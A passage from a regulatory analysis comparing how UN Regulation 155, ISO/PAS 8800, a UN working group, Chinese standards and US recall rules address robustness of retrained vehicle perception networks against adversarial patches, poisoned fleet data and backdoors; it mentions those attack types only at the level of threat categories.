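UN Regulation 155 requires a certified cybersecurity management system and a cybersecurity approval for each vehicle type. Under paragraph 7.2.2.2, the manufacturer must have processes to ensure that its risk assessment is "kept current" and to check whether its security measures still work against newly identified threats. This duty continues after production.

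It clearly applies when a new attack appears, but less clearly when the attacks stay the same and the network becomes weaker. Paragraph 8.1 covers some of these cases, because it requires the manufacturer to notify the authority of a modification that affects the vehicle type's technical performance with respect to cybersecurity. Whether a loss of resistance to printed patches is such a modification depends on whether a patch counts as a cyber threat. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components". A camera is such a component, but a patch on a road sign changes only the scene the camera records.

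Annex 5 lists threats that the manufacturer has to consider. It was written with networks of control units in mind, and perception attacks fit it unevenly:

| Attack | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch on a sign | Manipulating the information a sensor collects | Doubtful, since the example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor |
| Intruder who alters training data on a server | Attacks through back-end servers | Good if the altered data then affects vehicles |
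| Object left by the road for fleet cars to record | None | Poor |
| Tampered quantization tool | Software manipulated before the update process | Good |

The list is not exhaustive, because the manufacturer must also consider "other relevant threats". A manufacturer would have difficulty defending a risk assessment that left out the published patch attacks and physical backdoors. The regulation requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" of security measures before type approval but does not prescribe a test method, even for threats included in the assessment. It therefore does not expressly require a new attack on every retrained network.

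The working party on automated vehicles approved a supplement in September 2026 that clarifies the scope of Regulation 155, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until the rules settle who is responsible for patches, a manufacturer could leave them untested in both its driving safety case and its cybersecurity assessment, each time on the grounds that the other covers them.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is an international specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is voluntary, so a manufacturer has to follow it only if a contract requires it or the manufacturer's safety case claims conformity with it.

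The specification deals with data more directly than the UN regulations do. It gives a dataset its own life cycle, with safety requirements, verification and maintenance, much like software. For a network retrained on fleet data, this means checking whether the new images still meet the dataset's requirements, and whether those requirements anticipated planted scenes. The specification also covers measures during operation, where field monitoring can lead to a changed model and the manufacturer has to consider whether the safety argument still holds.

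The gap between the trained and the deployed network is also relevant to two other topics, verification of the AI system and confidence in the tools used to develop it. Engineers could use the tool-confidence topic to justify checks on a quantizer or compiler. Neither topic includes a universal robustness threshold, and confidence in a tool doesn't rule out a backdoor, because even a tool that nobody has tampered with can activate one.

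### The UN working group on AI

The World Forum's informal working group on AI is preparing a reference document on AI in regulated vehicle safety systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) records that the draft was unfinished in June 2026 and that the group asked for another year. The World Forum agreed, and the document is now due at its June 2027 session. Submissions are due 12 weeks before the session, so the group has to finish by about the end of March.

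The most direct statement about retraining in any of these UN texts is in a summary of the subject that apparently comes from this work: "retraining results in a new system version requiring re-validation, re-verification, re-assessment". GlobalAutoRegs adds that the new version is then released as a controlled update under Regulation 156. If regulators made this wording a requirement, a manufacturer could no longer rely on old validation results just because the function had stayed the same. But a reference document describes practice and isn't binding, and "re-validation" need not include tests on attacked images.

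GlobalAutoRegs reports that in August 2026 the group restructured the draft around risks in specification, training, data management, verification and operation. The list has no separate stage for quantization and compilation, which fall between training and operation. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the planned section on risk management treats data as "a safety-relevant engineering artefact" and covers traceability, monitoring and assurance arguments.

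GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025) lists two proposals for guidance on assessing datasets for automated driving systems, both submitted to the working party in September 2025. Because these are only proposals, they don't yet require manufacturers to submit their fleet data for assessment.

The Netherlands proposed a different approach in October 2026. Manufacturers would run an AI management system alongside their systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would include processes for data, validation and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal is meant to avoid both product-specific AI tests and "re-approval of model updates". This would suit a manufacturer that retrains every few weeks, since an authority could hardly repeat an approval each time. But an auditor would see a change-control process and might never see a robustness result for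 the network itself.

### China's standard and filing rules

China combines type approval with a requirement to file individual updates with the government. Its mandatory standard GB 44496-2024, in force for new vehicle types since January 2026, resembles Regulation 156 and requires an update management system, software identification, protection against tampering and a safe response to failed installations. The standard does not include a test of perception networks on attacked images.

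Unlike Regulation 156, notices from China's industry ministry in 2022 and 2025 require a manufacturer to file an over-the-air update before releasing it. If the update changes approved technical parameters, the manufacturer must first have the product's approval amended. Updates to higher levels of automated driving need the ministry's permission. An update that repairs a safety defect also falls under the market regulator's recall rules.

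A Chinese authority would learn of version 4.2 in the previous section's example before its release, even if the manufacturer concluded that no approval had to change. The authority could then ask questions, but the filing wouldn't show that robustness had survived unless the authority asked for evidence of it.

China published a separate mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative at the working party said the national rules build on the draft of GTR 26 but are more detailed.

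### Self-certification and recall in the United States

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the car's software before sale. None of those standards requires testing a perception network with adversarial images. A routine update that leaves the car in compliance requires no federal approval or filing.

In the US, a manufacturer's main duty begins when it discovers a safety defect. It must then notify NHTSA and the owners and provide a free remedy, which can itself be an over-the-air update. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and used such an update to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because cars that had received it had crashed. This kind of investigation is the closest the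 US system comes to testing an update for regressions.

A demonstrated patch attack could count as a defect if it creates an unreasonable risk to safety, but there is no specific duty to look for such attacks before releasing new weights. NHTSA has used mandatory crash reports to encourage several recalls of automated driving systems (Ballard Spahr, 2023). However, crash reports are a poor way to find lost robustness, because an investigator may not notice that a sticker caused the failure.

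Voluntary documents are more relevant to updated networks. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a process for managing the risk of planned and unplanned changes to driverless fleet vehicles (AVSC, 2023). A retrained network is a planned change, so a fleet operator could include a robustness regression test in that process. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, possible chapters include safety cases, validation methods and "post-deployment enhancement", and the agency is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.
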